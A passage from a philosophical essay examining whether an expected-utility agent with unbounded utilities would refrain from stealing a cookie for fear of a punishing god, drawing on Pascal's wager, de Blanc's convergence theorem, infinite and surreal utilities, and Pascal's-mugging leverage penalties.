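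Opposite hypotheses are therefore only roughly equal in complexity. A short, fixed set of instructions can turn a description of one god into a description of its opposite, so the two descriptions can't differ much in length. But a difference of ten binary digits changes the probability by a factor of 1,024, far more than the likelihood ratio of 10. The choice of programming language could produce a difference that large in either direction.

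The next table shows how much depends on this. Positive numbers are expected cookies in favour of leaving, ignoring the cookie itself:

| Rival's prior, relative to the theft-punishing god's | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 900 | 9,900 |
| Equal | 0 | 9,000 |
| 5 times | −4,000 | 5,000 |
| 10 times | −9,000 | 0 |
| 100 times | −99,000 | −90,000 |

The evidence from religious belief changes the agent's choice only if the prior for a god who would punish leaving the cookie is between about one and ten times the prior for a god who would punish stealing it. Below that range the agent would leave the cookie even without the evidence, and above it the agent takes the cookie despite the evidence. So the evidence can settle a close choice, but only for an agent that can compare the priors of two invented gods to within a factor of ten.

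Defenders of Pascal give several reasons to think invented gods are less probable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jordan would dismiss the outlandish ones because no tradition supports them. In the cookie jar case, this would count the same evidence twice, since the likelihood ratio already accounts for what people believe. William Lycan and George Schlesinger argue more convincingly that an absolutely perfect being is the simplest kind of god. Perfection implies all the other traditional qualities, whereas a description of a lesser god has to specify its qualities one by one.

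A perfect being would presumably be just, however, and a penalty of 10¹⁵ cookies for a theft that hurts nobody would be unjust. Duncan doubts that even the worst human being could deserve an infinite punishment, and a punishment a quadrillion times the size of the theft is also hard to defend. Lycan and Schlesinger's argument therefore supports a god who is in neither of the table's first two columns. It could still slightly favour the god who punishes theft, because overpunishing a thief is less unjust than punishing someone who has done nothing wrong. But a god unjust enough to impose the penalty may not share our opinion of theft either, so I don't expect this consideration to matter much.

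### Agreement against theft

The many-gods objection is weaker against the cookie argument than against Pascal in one respect. Pascal's reader has to choose one religion and give up the others, whereas the agent only has to leave the cookie alone, which Diderot's imam would also tell it to do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the objection to Pascal works only if the rival routes to salvation exclude one another. If the different religions shared a core of belief that was enough for salvation, not knowing God's favourite real number would not matter. Without such a core, the wagerer may be like Buridan's ass, which cannot choose between two equally attractive meals. Religions mostly agree that stealing is wrong, even though they rarely agree on which beliefs save people.

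Leaving a cookie also avoids a danger that Jackson and Rogers discuss under the name of Homer Simpson, the cartoon character who worries that going to the wrong church makes the true god angrier every week. A jealous god might prefer people who worship nobody to people who worship someone else, but an agent can leave a cookie without worshipping anyone. Even Hermes, whom the Greeks associated with thieves, wasn't known for punishing honest people.

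Existing religions therefore nearly all favor leaving the cookie, and listing more of them does not produce a god who would punish leaving it. The serious rivals are gods that no religion describes. Still, the religions' agreement doesn't add a further likelihood ratio to the one already in the calculation, because, as the earlier discussion of Norenzayan's theory suggested, societies have their own reasons to teach that gods dislike theft.

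### Gods who hide or reward doubt

In *Betting against Pascal's Wager* (1994), Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober find only one of the traditional objections to Pascal convincing, namely that he assumed a particular theology without justifying it. They also describe a world without a god, where undiscovered laws of nature give atheists eternal pleasure after death and believers eternal pain. Jackson and Rogers call this hypothesis "Atheism+". The equivalent in the cookie case would be a law of nature that penalised leaving cookies. Such a law would have the same effect on the agent as the rival god, so its probability belongs in q.

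A god who rewards doubt is more plausible than a law of that kind, because the god would have an intelligible motive. Duncan thinks scripture provides, at best, extremely weak evidence for a god who saves only Christians. He asks which of two perfect gods would be stranger. The first gives people too little evidence for Christianity and saves only those who believe it anyway. The second gives too little evidence of his own existence and saves only those who withhold belief for that reason. Both seem wrong to him, but the second at least rewards an intellectual virtue. He concludes that the moral advantage of the sceptic's god may offset the scriptural advantage of the Christian one, and that nobody can judge such small probabilities precisely enough to say which god is more likely.

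The agent has no reason to leave the cookie except a very small chance of punishment, and a god might disapprove of honesty that comes from this sort of calculation. William James similarly suspected that God might not reward people who believed for mercenary reasons like Pascal's. In the forum discussion *Pascal's wager re-examined*, a commenter imagines that our world is a simulation, and that its operator might punish characters who worship the operator because they have worked out that it exists, since they would be spoiling its fun.

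But Duncan's argument does not transfer very well to the agent at the jar. The sceptic's god objects to the Christian wagerer's believing something on insufficient evidence. The agent gives the theft-punishing god a probability of one in a hundred billion, so it is not believing too readily. A god who cared about good reasoning could object only to the agent's caution, and would have to think that caution bad enough to deserve a penalty of 10¹⁵ cookies.

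A deceptive rival is more of a threat to the tie-break. Suppose the rival god tests people by spreading the belief that theft will be punished, then punishes everyone who falls for it. Widespread belief is then evidence for the rival as well. If deceivers account for half of the rival's prior, and they make the belief as likely as the theft-punishing god does, the rival's probability rises to 5.5 × 10⁻¹². The balance in favour of leaving the cookie falls from 9,000 to 4,500. Deceivers would have to account for about 99.99 per cent of the rival's prior to restore the tie, and there seems to be no reason to think they do.

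The agent also can't adopt Duncan's verdict that we are unable to make the comparison. To maximise expected utility, it needs a prior probability for each god, and if it is unsure of that prior, it averages the candidates. If it thinks the rival's prior is equally likely to be 10⁻¹³ or 10⁻¹⁰, the average is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, and it takes the cookie by a margin of about 40,000. An agent could refuse to assign any prior, but then the fourth premise of the cookie argument would no longer determine what it should do.

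### Gods nobody has thought of

Cargile's method generates infinitely many gods, so the agent cannot list them all. But it only needs to know the total probability of the gods who would punish taking the cookie and the total probability of those who would punish leaving it. Probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so even infinitely many gods can have a small total probability, and most of Cargile's gods presumably don't care whether the agent takes the cookie.

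Jackson and Rogers respond to the objection that there are endlessly many possible gods by arguing that every decision has infinitely many possible circumstances. They argue that decision theory would never recommend anything if it had to include them all, so we should leave most of them out when choosing a religion, as we do in any other decision. This works for ordinary decisions because the possibilities we leave out would rarely change the answer. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can safely ignore the chance that umbrellas attract meteorites. But leaving out gods could change the decision about the cookie, because the omitted gods carry the same penalty as the included ones and together may be more probable.

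Others would limit the wager to the options that a particular person takes seriously. The article *Pascal, Pascalberg, and friends* argues that some people are blameless, or even praiseworthy, for ignoring every religion but one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Paul Saka points out that Pascal's contemporaries knew of paganism, Judaism, Islam and several kinds of Protestantism, and could easily have imagined more. A god nobody considered could still punish the agent, even if the agent was blameless for ignoring it.

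Michael Rota (2016), in *A Better Version of Pascal's Wager*, avoids the problem by addressing people who can reasonably give Christianity a probability of at least one-half, since no rival can then be more probable. The agent at the jar is far from that position. Suppose it gives a total probability of one in a thousand to unfamiliar gods who would punish taking the cookie, and about the same to unfamiliar gods who would punish leaving it. If these totals differ by one part in a million, the difference is 10⁻⁹. With the punishment in the running example, that difference is worth a million cookies, compared with 9,000 for the religious evidence.

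The usual argument that the totals must be equal pairs every unfamiliar god with an opposite, but the two gods in a pair need not be equally probable. An agent with no information about such gods might reasonably treat the two sides alike, and then the 9,000 would stand. It could no longer justify doing so once it learned anything that bore even slightly on what gods might want. Humans would have no idea which side the resulting difference favored.

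The two threats therefore cancel only if the gods' probabilities match very closely. With punishments of 10¹⁵ and priors of 10⁻¹², the probabilities have to match to within one part in a thousand, or the difference in expected punishment outweighs the cookie. Once the evidence has raised the probability of the theft-punishing god to 10⁻¹¹, the rival's probability has to be within one part in ten thousand of that. Each time both punishments become ten times worse, the probabilities have to match ten times more closely.

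## What happens when the punishment has no upper limit

So far the theft-punishing god and the rival god have threatened the same punishment, which means the agent should obey whichever is more probable. But the third premise of the cookie argument is that for any punishment there is a worse one. A very improbable god can then outweigh a more probable one by threatening a much worse punishment.

### Gods with unequal punishments

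Suppose the agent thinks of a second rival god, who would punish leaving the cookie with a loss of 10³⁰ cookies. The agent gives this god a probability of 10⁻²⁰, a billion times less than that of the theft-punishing god. The expected loss is still 10⁻²⁰ × 10³⁰ = 10¹⁰ cookies, so the agent should now take the cookie. Then it thinks of another theft-punishing god, less probable again, with a punishment of 10⁵⁰:

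| God | Punishes | Probability | Punishment | Expected loss | Better act so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First theft-punishing god | Taking | 10⁻¹¹ | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴ | Leave |
| First rival | Leaving | 10⁻¹² | 10¹⁵ | 10³ | Leave |
| Second rival | Leaving | 10⁻²⁰ | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁰ | Take |
| Second theft-punishing god | Taking | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁵⁰ | 10²⁰ | Leave |

A fifth god could reverse the verdict again.

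The evidence from religious belief no longer determines the choice. When both punishments were 10¹⁵, it moved the balance from zero to 9,000 cookies in favour of leaving, but the second rival outweighs that advantage by a factor of about a million. The first theft-punishing god could outweigh the second rival only if the likelihood ratio were above 10 million, and the highest ratio that seemed defensible was 35. Religious belief may also be some evidence for the second theft-punishing god, but that god already outweighs the second rival by a factor of ten billion, so making it ten times as probable would not change the choice.

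These probabilities are invented, and a sceptic could argue that a god with a punishment of 10³⁰ should get a probability far below 10⁻²⁰. The reversals would stop only if the probabilities kept falling at least as fast as the punishments rose, however large the punishments got. Some priors do fall this fast, but an agent would need a reason to adopt one.

### An endless series of punishments

The agent might try to escape the reversals by considering all the gods at once. Take only the theft-punishing gods to begin with, and divide the running probability of 10⁻¹¹ among infinitely many of them. The first gets half of it, the second a quarter, and the *n*th gets 10⁻¹¹ × 2⁻ⁿ. Let the *n*th god's punishment be 4ⁿ cookies. Each god is half as probable as the one before but four times as harsh, so the expected loss doubles each time:

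10⁻¹¹ × 2⁻ⁿ × 4ⁿ = 10⁻¹¹ × 2ⁿ

| Gods counted | Largest punishment | Total expected loss, in cookies |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 0.0007 |
| 36 | 4.7 × 10²¹ | 1.4 |
| 50 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 22,500 |
| 100 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ |

The total expected punishment is infinite, even though every punishment is finite and the gods' combined probability is only one in a hundred billion. If no god punishes leaving the cookie, leaving it is still clearly the better choice, because taking it is infinitely bad. Evidence doesn't affect this choice. If every god were a trillion times less probable, the agent would only have to count about 40 more gods before the total exceeded the value of one cookie.

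The best-known sum of this kind comes from the *St Petersburg game*. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins 2ⁿ dollars if the first heads comes on the *n*th toss. The chance of this is 2⁻ⁿ, so each possible length of the game adds 2⁻ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 dollar to the expected winnings. The game has no maximum length, so the expected winnings are infinite. Someone who values every dollar equally should pay any price to play, although half of all games pay only $2.

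One common answer is that no casino could honour the bet. If it can pay at most 2⁴⁰ dollars, about $1.1 trillion, the game is worth only $41. But an omnipotent god has no such limit on the punishment it can inflict. The agent is also worse off than the gambler, who can decline to play, because it must either take the cookie from the jar or leave it, and some gods may punish either choice.

### Gods on both sides

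Now let the odd-numbered gods in the series punish taking the cookie and the even-numbered gods punish leaving it. In units of 10⁻¹¹ cookies, the balance in favour of leaving is

2 − 4 + 8 − 16 + 32 − …

and the running totals are 2, −2, 6, −10, 22 and so on. After 50 gods the total favours taking the cookie by about 7,500 cookies. After 51 it favours leaving by 15,000, and after 52 it favours taking by 30,000. An agent with more computing time would consider more gods, but it would get no closer to an answer.

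In other cases the answer depends on the order in which the agent adds. Suppose that each theft-punishing god in the original series has a rival with exactly the same probability and punishment. This looks like the perfect balance that would let the agent ignore both sides. But the agent can pair the gods in several ways, each of which counts every god exactly once:

| Pairing | Balance in favour of leaving, in units of 10⁻¹¹ cookies | Better act |
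|---|---|---|
| Each theft-punishing god with its equal | (2 − 2) + (4 − 4) + (8 − 8) + … = 0 | Take, for the cookie itself |
| Each rival with the next harsher theft-punishing god | 2 + (4 − 2) + (8 − 4) + …, growing without limit | Leave |
| Each theft-punishing god with the next harsher rival | −2 + (2 − 4) + (4 − 8) + …, falling without limit | Take |

Mathematicians normally define an expected value by adding up the gains and the losses separately and then subtracting. The order of addition then doesn't matter, but this method works only if at least one of the two totals is finite, and here both are infinite.

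Religious belief doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose it is evidence that makes every theft-punishing god ten times as probable. The first pairing now favours leaving the cookie. But the agent could instead pair each theft-punishing god with the rival four places further along, whose threat carries an expected loss 16 times as large as the god's original one. The balance in favour of leaving the cookie then falls without limit again. Before the evidence, moving the rivals by one place was enough.

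Expected utility theory has no rule for adding up the smallest punishments first, because the ways the world might be do not come in a sequence. Such a rule would not always help anyway, since the series 2 − 4 + 8 − 16 + … is already in order of size and still has no sum.

### De Blanc's theorem

Someone might hope that a sensible agent would never have probabilities like these. Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that a large class of agents cannot avoid them. His agent does not know how the world will respond to its next act. It considers every computable hypothesis that fits its observations, meaning every hypothesis that a program could spell out, and gives each one a probability above zero. The theorem needs two further assumptions:

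- The probabilities have a computable floor. Given the description of a hypothesis, a program could calculate a positive number that the probability is certain not to fall below. Simplicity priors typically meet this condition.
- The utilities are unbounded in a way that a program can track. There is a computable function that itself grows without limit, and the size of the utility, whether positive or negative, is always at least as great as the function's value.

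Under these assumptions, the sum that should give the expected utility of an untried act never settles on a finite value.

The reason is the one that makes Pascal's mugging work: the stakes can grow faster than a simplicity prior shrinks. A program of 1,000 binary digits has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹, but in a reasonably compact language that is ample room to describe the mugger's 3^^^^3 victims. The proof turns this into a general result in three steps:

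1. List all the programs that calculate a number, and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs produces. No computable function f can stay above B. If one did, a programmer could write a program that works out its own position n in the list and produces f(n) + 1, so B(n) would be larger than f(n) after all. A small extension of this argument shows that B exceeds any given computable function infinitely often.
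2. Turn each program into a hypothesis about the world. According to the hypothesis, everything has happened just as the agent observed, and its next act will have an outcome at least as good or as bad as the program's number is large.
3. Because the probabilities have a computable floor, there is a computable function that is always at least as large as one divided by the probability of these hypotheses. B exceeds that function infinitely often. For infinitely many hypotheses, then, the probability multiplied by the stakes is at least 1, and a sum with infinitely many terms of that size cannot converge.

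De Blanc's later paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly, such as AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. If the agent's utilities have no lower limit, the expected utility of every policy is either minus infinity or undefined. If they have no upper limit either, it is undefined for every policy. More experience doesn't help, because infinitely many hypotheses with enormous stakes will always fit what the agent has seen, and observations never make a hypothesis that correctly predicted them less probable.

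This theorem does not directly cover the cookie jar, because the enormous outcomes in de Blanc's proof occur whatever the agent does next. They would cancel for an agent that compared taking with leaving under each hypothesis before adding up the differences. But the same construction works for gods who care about the cookie. For each program, there is a hypothesis on which a god punishes only taking, by at least the program's number, and another on which a god punishes only leaving. The sum of the differences then includes infinitely many terms of at least 1 in favor of each choice, so this comparison fails too.

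An agent can avoid the result by violating one of the assumptions. The later paper assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. De Blanc calls this perhaps his most questionable assumption, since it is like supposing that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about the families themselves. If the agent cares about the world directly, the theorem does not apply, and whether expected utilities exist depends on the particular utility function. An agent could also assign zero probability to some computable worlds, but it would then be ruling out coherent hypotheses.

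A stranger exception is a utility function that no program can compute. De Blanc's example is an agent that values a sequence of perceptions by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces it. This scale has no upper limit, yet every policy has a finite expected utility. This exception would not help the cookie argument, because a punishment measured in cookies is easy to compute. De Blanc thinks the simplest remedy may be a bounded utility function, which would mean giving up the third premise.

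An agent may have no best choice even when all its expected utilities are finite. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which extends AIXI to more general utility functions, describes an agent that should eventually perform a certain action but always does better by waiting one more step. In the cookie jar example, the equivalent would be a god whose anger at the theft shrank every day the agent waited. The agent could compare any two dates for taking the cookie, but no date would be best.

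### Infinite punishment

Every punishment considered so far has been finite, even in the endless series. But many believers describe hell as everlasting, and an agent might count it as infinitely bad. This creates a separate problem, even if there is only one god.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the best reason for maximising expected utility in a single choice, does not cover such an agent. *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* (Bartha, 2007) explains that the theorem requires that, for any three outcomes the agent ranks as best, middling and worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middling one. Here the best outcome is getting the cookie, the middling one is going without, and the worst is hell. If hell is infinitely bad, a gamble with any chance of hell is worse than going without, and a gamble with no chance of hell is better. No gamble is exactly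 as good, so the condition fails.

*Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (Hájek, 2003) argues that Pascal's conclusion does not follow from his premises even if the agent maximises expected utility. Pascal assumed that only someone who wagers for God has an infinite expected utility, but a *mixed strategy*, which leaves the choice of act to chance, can have one too. Suppose a person tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so this strategy is worth as much as wagering for God outright. The same is true of wagering for God only if a lottery ticket wins, or only if a meteor passes through a mountain by quantum tunnelling.

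Hájek then goes further, developing a point that Antony Duff made in 1986. Whatever people do, there is some chance that they will end up wagering for God. Someone who ignores the question and goes for a beer might be converted next year. If that chance is above zero, having the beer also has infinite expected utility, and so does every other act. Because any chance above zero gives the same infinite expected utility, Pascal can ignore how improbable God is, but he also can't distinguish a firm decision to believe from a remote chance of believing.

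At the jar, everything becomes infinitely bad instead of infinitely good. If a theft-punishing god with a probability of 10⁻¹¹ would inflict an infinite punishment, taking the cookie has an expected utility of minus infinity. But an agent that decides to leave the cookie might still take it, through a fault or a change of mind. Let the chance of this be one in a million. The chance that it takes the cookie and that the god exists is then 10⁻¹⁷, and

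10⁻¹⁷ × (−∞) = −∞

so leaving the cookie is infinitely bad too. A rival god has the same effect more directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mentions one from the literature, Michael Martin's "perverse master", who punishes the people who wager for him and rewards the people who don't.

Bartha gives a secular example. Alex meets a highwayman and regards being murdered as infinitely bad. Cooperating with a violent robber means certain death, whereas running will save Alex if the robber is unfit. Running is obviously sensible, but both choices carry some chance of murder, so both have an expected utility of minus infinity. People make reasonable decisions of this kind, which suggests that the fault lies in how the theory represents infinite losses.

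### Choosing the lower probability of an infinite loss

The simplest repair comes from the philosopher George Schlesinger. When several acts have infinite expected utility, his advice, as Hájek quotes it, is to "try and increase the probability of obtaining the prospective prize". The corresponding rule for punishments is to choose the act with the lowest probability of an infinite loss.

Suppose the theft-punishing god and one rival each have a prior probability of 10⁻¹² and would inflict the same infinite punishment. After the agent learns about religious belief, taking the cookie carries a 10⁻¹¹ probability of infinite loss, while leaving it carries a probability of only 10⁻¹². The one-in-a-million chance of taking the cookie by accident raises the second probability to 1.000009 × 10⁻¹², which doesn't change the decision. The agent leaves the cookie because of the evidence.

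Evidence has even more influence with an infinite punishment than with a finite one. With a punishment of 10¹⁵, the agent could take the cookie if the two gods' probabilities differed by less than 10⁻¹⁵. With an infinite punishment, any difference, even 10⁻¹⁰⁰, would be enough to make the agent give up the cookie or anything else of finite value. The direction of the difference still depends on the priors.

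Hájek grants that Schlesinger's principle is plausible, but points out that it is an addition to Pascal's argument. Bartha calls it ad hoc unless it follows from a systematic account of preferences. The principle applies only when the prizes or punishments are equal, so it cannot guide the agent's choice when one god's hell is worse than another's.

### Relative utilities

Bartha provides such an account by replacing utilities with ratios. He measures the utility of an outcome A relative to an outcome B from a *base-point* Z, which must be no better than either. When all the utilities are ordinary numbers, the relative utility is how far A is above Z divided by how far B is above Z:

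(u(A) − u(Z)) / (u(B) − u(Z))

A is infinitely good relative to B if the agent would give up B for a gamble that offers any chance of A, however small, and otherwise gives Z. This definition uses only preferences between gambles, so the agent never has to multiply by infinity. Bartha keeps all the standard conditions on preferences except the one that infinite values violate, and proves that the agent can then choose by maximising expected utility relative to the best available outcome.

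For the cookie, the base-point has to be hell, since it must be at least as bad as everything else that could happen. Seen from there, having a cookie and not having one are about equally good. Bartha calls a general version of this idea the Parallax Postulate, after the way very distant stars seem to keep their positions as the earth moves. He regards it as sensible but optional. With it, the table becomes:

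| | Theft-punishing god | Rival god | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the cookie | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Leave the cookie | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Before the evidence, taking the cookie and leaving it carry the same risk of hell, and both have an expected relative utility of 1 − 10⁻¹². The cookie can break this tie, because Bartha keeps the condition that a gamble improves when a better prize replaces a worse one and the probabilities stay the same. After the evidence, taking the cookie has an expected relative utility of 1 − 10⁻¹¹, while leaving it still has 1 − 10⁻¹², so the agent leaves it.

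The agent made these same choices when the punishments were finite and equal, and they now follow from a general theory. As Bartha points out, the theory also makes forgiving gods irrelevant. If a god would send nobody to hell, every entry in that god's column is 1, so the column cannot affect the choice. Many believers think that God forgives thieves who repent. In the cookie argument, their belief gives the agent no reason to leave the cookie, except to the extent that it makes an unforgiving god more probable.

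In *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, Oppy criticizes Bartha for excluding infinitesimal probabilities. Oppy argues that if infinite utilities are acceptable, infinitesimal probabilities should be too. An agent that considers infinitely many gods equally plausible might well want to use them, because giving each god the same positive real probability would make the total exceed 1.

### Surreal punishments

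Another repair keeps infinite utilities but represents them with John Conway's *surreal numbers*, which include all the real numbers along with infinite and infinitesimal ones. The simplest infinite one, ω, is larger than every whole number. Unlike the infinity in Pascal's calculation, it obeys the usual rules of arithmetic, so half of ω is smaller than ω, ω + 1 is larger, and ω − ω is zero. In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2020) proved a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for surreal utilities and probabilities.

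The agent can therefore return to its earlier rule, which was to leave the cookie if (p − q) × L exceeds 1, and let the punishment L be ω. Before the evidence, p and q are equal, so the product is zero and the agent takes the cookie. Afterwards the product is

(10⁻¹¹ − 10⁻¹²) × ω = 9 × 10⁻¹² × ω

which is infinite, and the agent leaves it. Hájek's objection also disappears, since a one-in-a-million chance of an infinite loss is now a million times less bad than the loss itself. An infinitesimal probability can even cancel an infinite punishment. If there were only one god, with a probability of 1/ω and a punishment of ω, the expected punishment would be exactly one cookie and the agent would be indifferent.

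Chen and Rubio test their theory on an agent choosing between atheism and the worship of Zeus, Athena or Apollo. Zeus damns everyone except his followers, Athena saves everyone, and Apollo saves only atheists. Worshipping Zeus is best if the probabilities are 50 per cent for Zeus, 30 for Athena, 10 for Apollo and 10 for no god. If they are 10, 20, 20 and 50 per cent respectively, atheism is best. Chen and Rubio conclude that Pascal's argument is mathematically coherent but cannot bypass the evidence about which god exists, as Pascal had hoped it would. This result suits the cookie argument, which was never meant to bypass the evidence.

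Hájek had considered surreal utilities and found them unfaithful to Pascal, who thought that nothing could be better than salvation. If salvation is worth ω, then ω + 1 would be better and ω² would be infinitely better. This objection does not apply to the cookie argument, which assumes that there is no worst punishment. But under that assumption, the earlier reversals can recur.

### Worse hells and longer lists

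Suppose the second rival, whose probability is 10⁻²⁰, now threatens a punishment of ω², while the theft-punishing god, whose probability is 10⁻¹¹, threatens ω. Since ω² is ω times as large as ω, the rival outweighs the theft-punishing god at any ordinary probability above zero, and the agent takes the cookie. Another theft-punishing god threatening ω³ would reverse the agent's choice. The weak evidence from religion has no effect in either case, because multiplying a probability by ten cannot make up for an infinite difference in punishment.

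Chen and Rubio's own example gives the same result. If Apollo's reward for atheists belongs to a high enough order of infinity, atheism is best even when Zeus is five times as probable as Apollo. The calculation favors Zeus again only if the agent gives Apollo an infinitesimal probability. Relative utilities are a little more flexible, since the result depends on the agent's preferences. An agent that would accept an ordinary hell rather than run any risk of the worse one should still base its choice on the rival god.

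The repairs are also incomplete when there are infinitely many gods. Bartha's test and Chen and Rubio's theory both assume a finite number of states of the world. Chen and Rubio say that the infinite case is work in progress and depends on further developments in mathematics. Every punishment in the series that grew as 4ⁿ was finite, so a way to represent infinite punishments does not help. The agent needs a rule for adding up infinitely many terms, and Schlesinger's principle doesn't supply one, because none of those gods would inflict an infinite loss.

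All three repairs let weak evidence decide the agent's choice, but only between finitely many gods whose infinite punishments are equal and whose priors are close. An agent with unbounded utilities has no general reason to satisfy those conditions, so we can't assume it will avoid theft in case a god is watching. Without a repair, its theory may not rank the two acts, and its choice will then depend on details unrelated to gods. In most programming languages, for example, subtracting infinity from infinity gives "not a number", which is neither greater nor less than any other value. A program that takes the cookie only if the balance favours taking it would therefore leave it, while one that leaves the cookie only if the balance favours leaving it would take it.

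## Lowering or ignoring small probabilities

An agent with unbounded utilities could avoid these reversals by giving a god a lower prior the worse its punishment is, or by leaving the priors alone and ignoring every probability below some threshold. Either change can get the agent its cookie, but both also affect how it responds to real but unlikely dangers.

### Priors that fall as the stakes rise

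The forum post *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends lowering small probabilities. "Recklessness" here means chasing huge outcomes at tiny probabilities, and the dogmatist avoids it by being extremely confident that Pascal's mugger is lying or mistaken. The post concedes that this will not prevent every long-shot gamble, since a prior can fall as the stakes rise but not fast enough to offset them.

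*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* compares three rates at which the probability of a mugger keeping his promise could fall as the promised reward rises. If the probability falls more slowly than the reward rises, a mugger who is refused can always improve his offer by promising more. If it falls equally fast or faster, promising more never helps him. The essay argues for the equal rate because the victim then gives the same answer whether the mugger asks for the money all at once or in instalments. Instead of $20, he might ask for a penny 2,000 times and promise a correspondingly smaller reward each time. A victim whose probabilities fall faster than the rewards rise may accept every one of these small deals but refuse the single large one.

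Probabilities can add up to 1 without falling nearly this fast, as the earlier series of gods showed, so the agent needs a further reason to lower them.

The economist Robin Hanson, responding to Yudkowsky's original post, suggested a reason to assign such threats a low probability. He proposed that a random person's claims about their abilities should have little correlation with states of the world in which many people get hurt. Very few people can ever decide what happens to a vast number of others, so anyone who seems to be in that position should doubt it.

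In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky developed this into a *leverage penalty*, a rule that lowers a hypothesis's prior in proportion to how much one agent's choice would affect if the hypothesis were true. Suppose that at most 10 people can be solely responsible for any one event, and that at most 10 such events settle how a person's life turns out. A world of N people then contains at most 100N cases of one person deciding another's fate. Somebody who decides the fate of X people accounts for X of those cases, so at most 100N/X people can have that much influence. An agent that knew nothing else about its position should therefore assign a probability of at most 100/X to being one of them.

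The simplest way to apply the penalty to the cookie is to divide the prior by the punishment. The running prior of 10⁻¹² becomes 10⁻¹²/L, and religious belief still makes it ten times larger, so the expected loss is

(10⁻¹¹ / L) × L = 10⁻¹¹ cookies

however large the punishment. A punishment of 10¹⁵ has a posterior probability of 10⁻²⁶ and a punishment of 10⁵⁰ has one of 10⁻⁶¹, and either is worth a hundred-billionth of a cookie to avoid. The agent takes the cookie. Only evidence with a likelihood ratio above a trillion would stop it, far more than religious belief could provide.

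Yudkowsky points out that the leverage penalty is not enough by itself. If infinitely many gods each contributed an expected loss of 10⁻¹¹ cookies, the total would still be infinite. He therefore combines it with the usual penalty for complexity. In the earlier series, where the *n*th god had a probability of 10⁻¹¹ × 2⁻ⁿ and a punishment of 4ⁿ, dividing each probability by the punishment leaves an expected loss of 10⁻¹¹ × 2⁻ⁿ, and these losses add up to 10⁻¹¹. If the gods alternate between punishing taking and punishing leaving, the balance in favour of leaving is a third of that, in whatever order the agent adds them. De Blanc's theorem does not apply, because no program can compute a positive lower bound for probabilities that shrink this fast.

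Yudkowsky argues that an agent cannot raise every tiny probability out of modesty, because the total would exceed 1. If it gave at least 10⁻¹¹ to each of a trillion incompatible gods, their probabilities would add up to at least 10. This answers someone who might object that no fallible agent should be as confident as 10⁻²⁶ implies, since nobody could make 10²⁶ such statements and expect to be wrong only once.

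### Punishments that fall on the agent alone

Hanson's reasoning fits the mugger, who threatens enormous numbers of people, much better than the cookie case, where the theft-punishing god threatens only the agent. If the god punishes all thieves, all agents have equal influence over their own fates, so the agent's position is not rare. An agent that applied the penalty only where the counting argument supports it would keep its posterior of 10⁻¹¹ and its expected loss of 10,000 cookies, and would not steal the cookie.

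The argument might still work if the agent counted something other than people. Yudkowsky notes that it applies to any points in a network of causes and effects, so the agent could count moments of its own life. If the punishment for theft is a quadrillion years of pain, what happens at the jar affects an enormous number of later moments, and a moment picked at random is very unlikely to have so much influence. But this covers only punishments that are bad because they last a long time, and a god could also make the pain more intense. The agent would also have to treat the present as a random draw from its whole existence, including an afterlife that it doubts, which is much harder to accept than the original argument.

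In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky considered a different penalty that would cover some of these cases. It lowers the probability of any hypothesis that would take a great deal of computing time or memory to simulate. Simulating a quadrillion years of pain would take a lot of both, even with only one victim. But simulating the galaxies would too, so an agent with this prior might conclude that the stars it sees are only an image, since an image would take less memory than real stars.

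The agent could divide the god's probability by the size of the punishment, regardless of who suffers it, as the calculation above did. Its beliefs would then depend on its tastes, since an agent that minded the punishment twice as much would have to consider the god half as likely on the same evidence. A commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* objects to this whole approach because probabilities are supposed to describe the world. If the utilities spoil a calculation, the commenter argues, the agent should change them or its decision rule. This seems right to me as a criticism of dividing by punishments in general, but less so of Hanson's argument, which is about how common a certain position in the world could be.

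Another commenter describes a world where great influence is not so rare. A being runs an enormous number of simulated civilisations one after another. In each, it offers a few people the chance to keep a speck of dust out of one person's eye in every later simulation. Perhaps one person in a billion gets the offer, which is far more than the penalty allows. The counting argument does not cover this case because it applies only to decisions that settle somebody's whole fate, and sparing someone a speck of dust does not.

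### Dismissing strong evidence

Yudkowsky himself worries that the leverage penalty could make an agent ignore overwhelming evidence. In his story, a shabby stranger asks for five dollars to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). The person he asks gives the stranger's claim a probability of about one in a googolplex and refuses. The stranger then tears open the sky and appears in the gap, surrounded by blue fire. The person still refuses, because no experience that fits into a human brain could outweigh a prior that low, and a brain malfunction would always be a more likely explanation.

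He also gives a more realistic example. A physicist finds simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy, but they imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people. Her colleague has to reject the equations, however well they fit, because if they were true, humanity could affect too many lives.

The penalty does not always make the agent this stubborn, because the agent also multiplies by the stakes. Suppose the agent at the jar watches a thief turn to stone while a voice from the sky explains why, and this evidence has a likelihood ratio of 10¹³. The evidence raises the penalised prior of 10⁻²⁷ to a posterior of 10⁻¹⁴. Multiplying this by a punishment of 10¹⁵ gives an expected loss of 10 cookies, so the agent leaves the jar alone. It responds to the strength of the evidence and not to the size of the threat, which seems reasonable.

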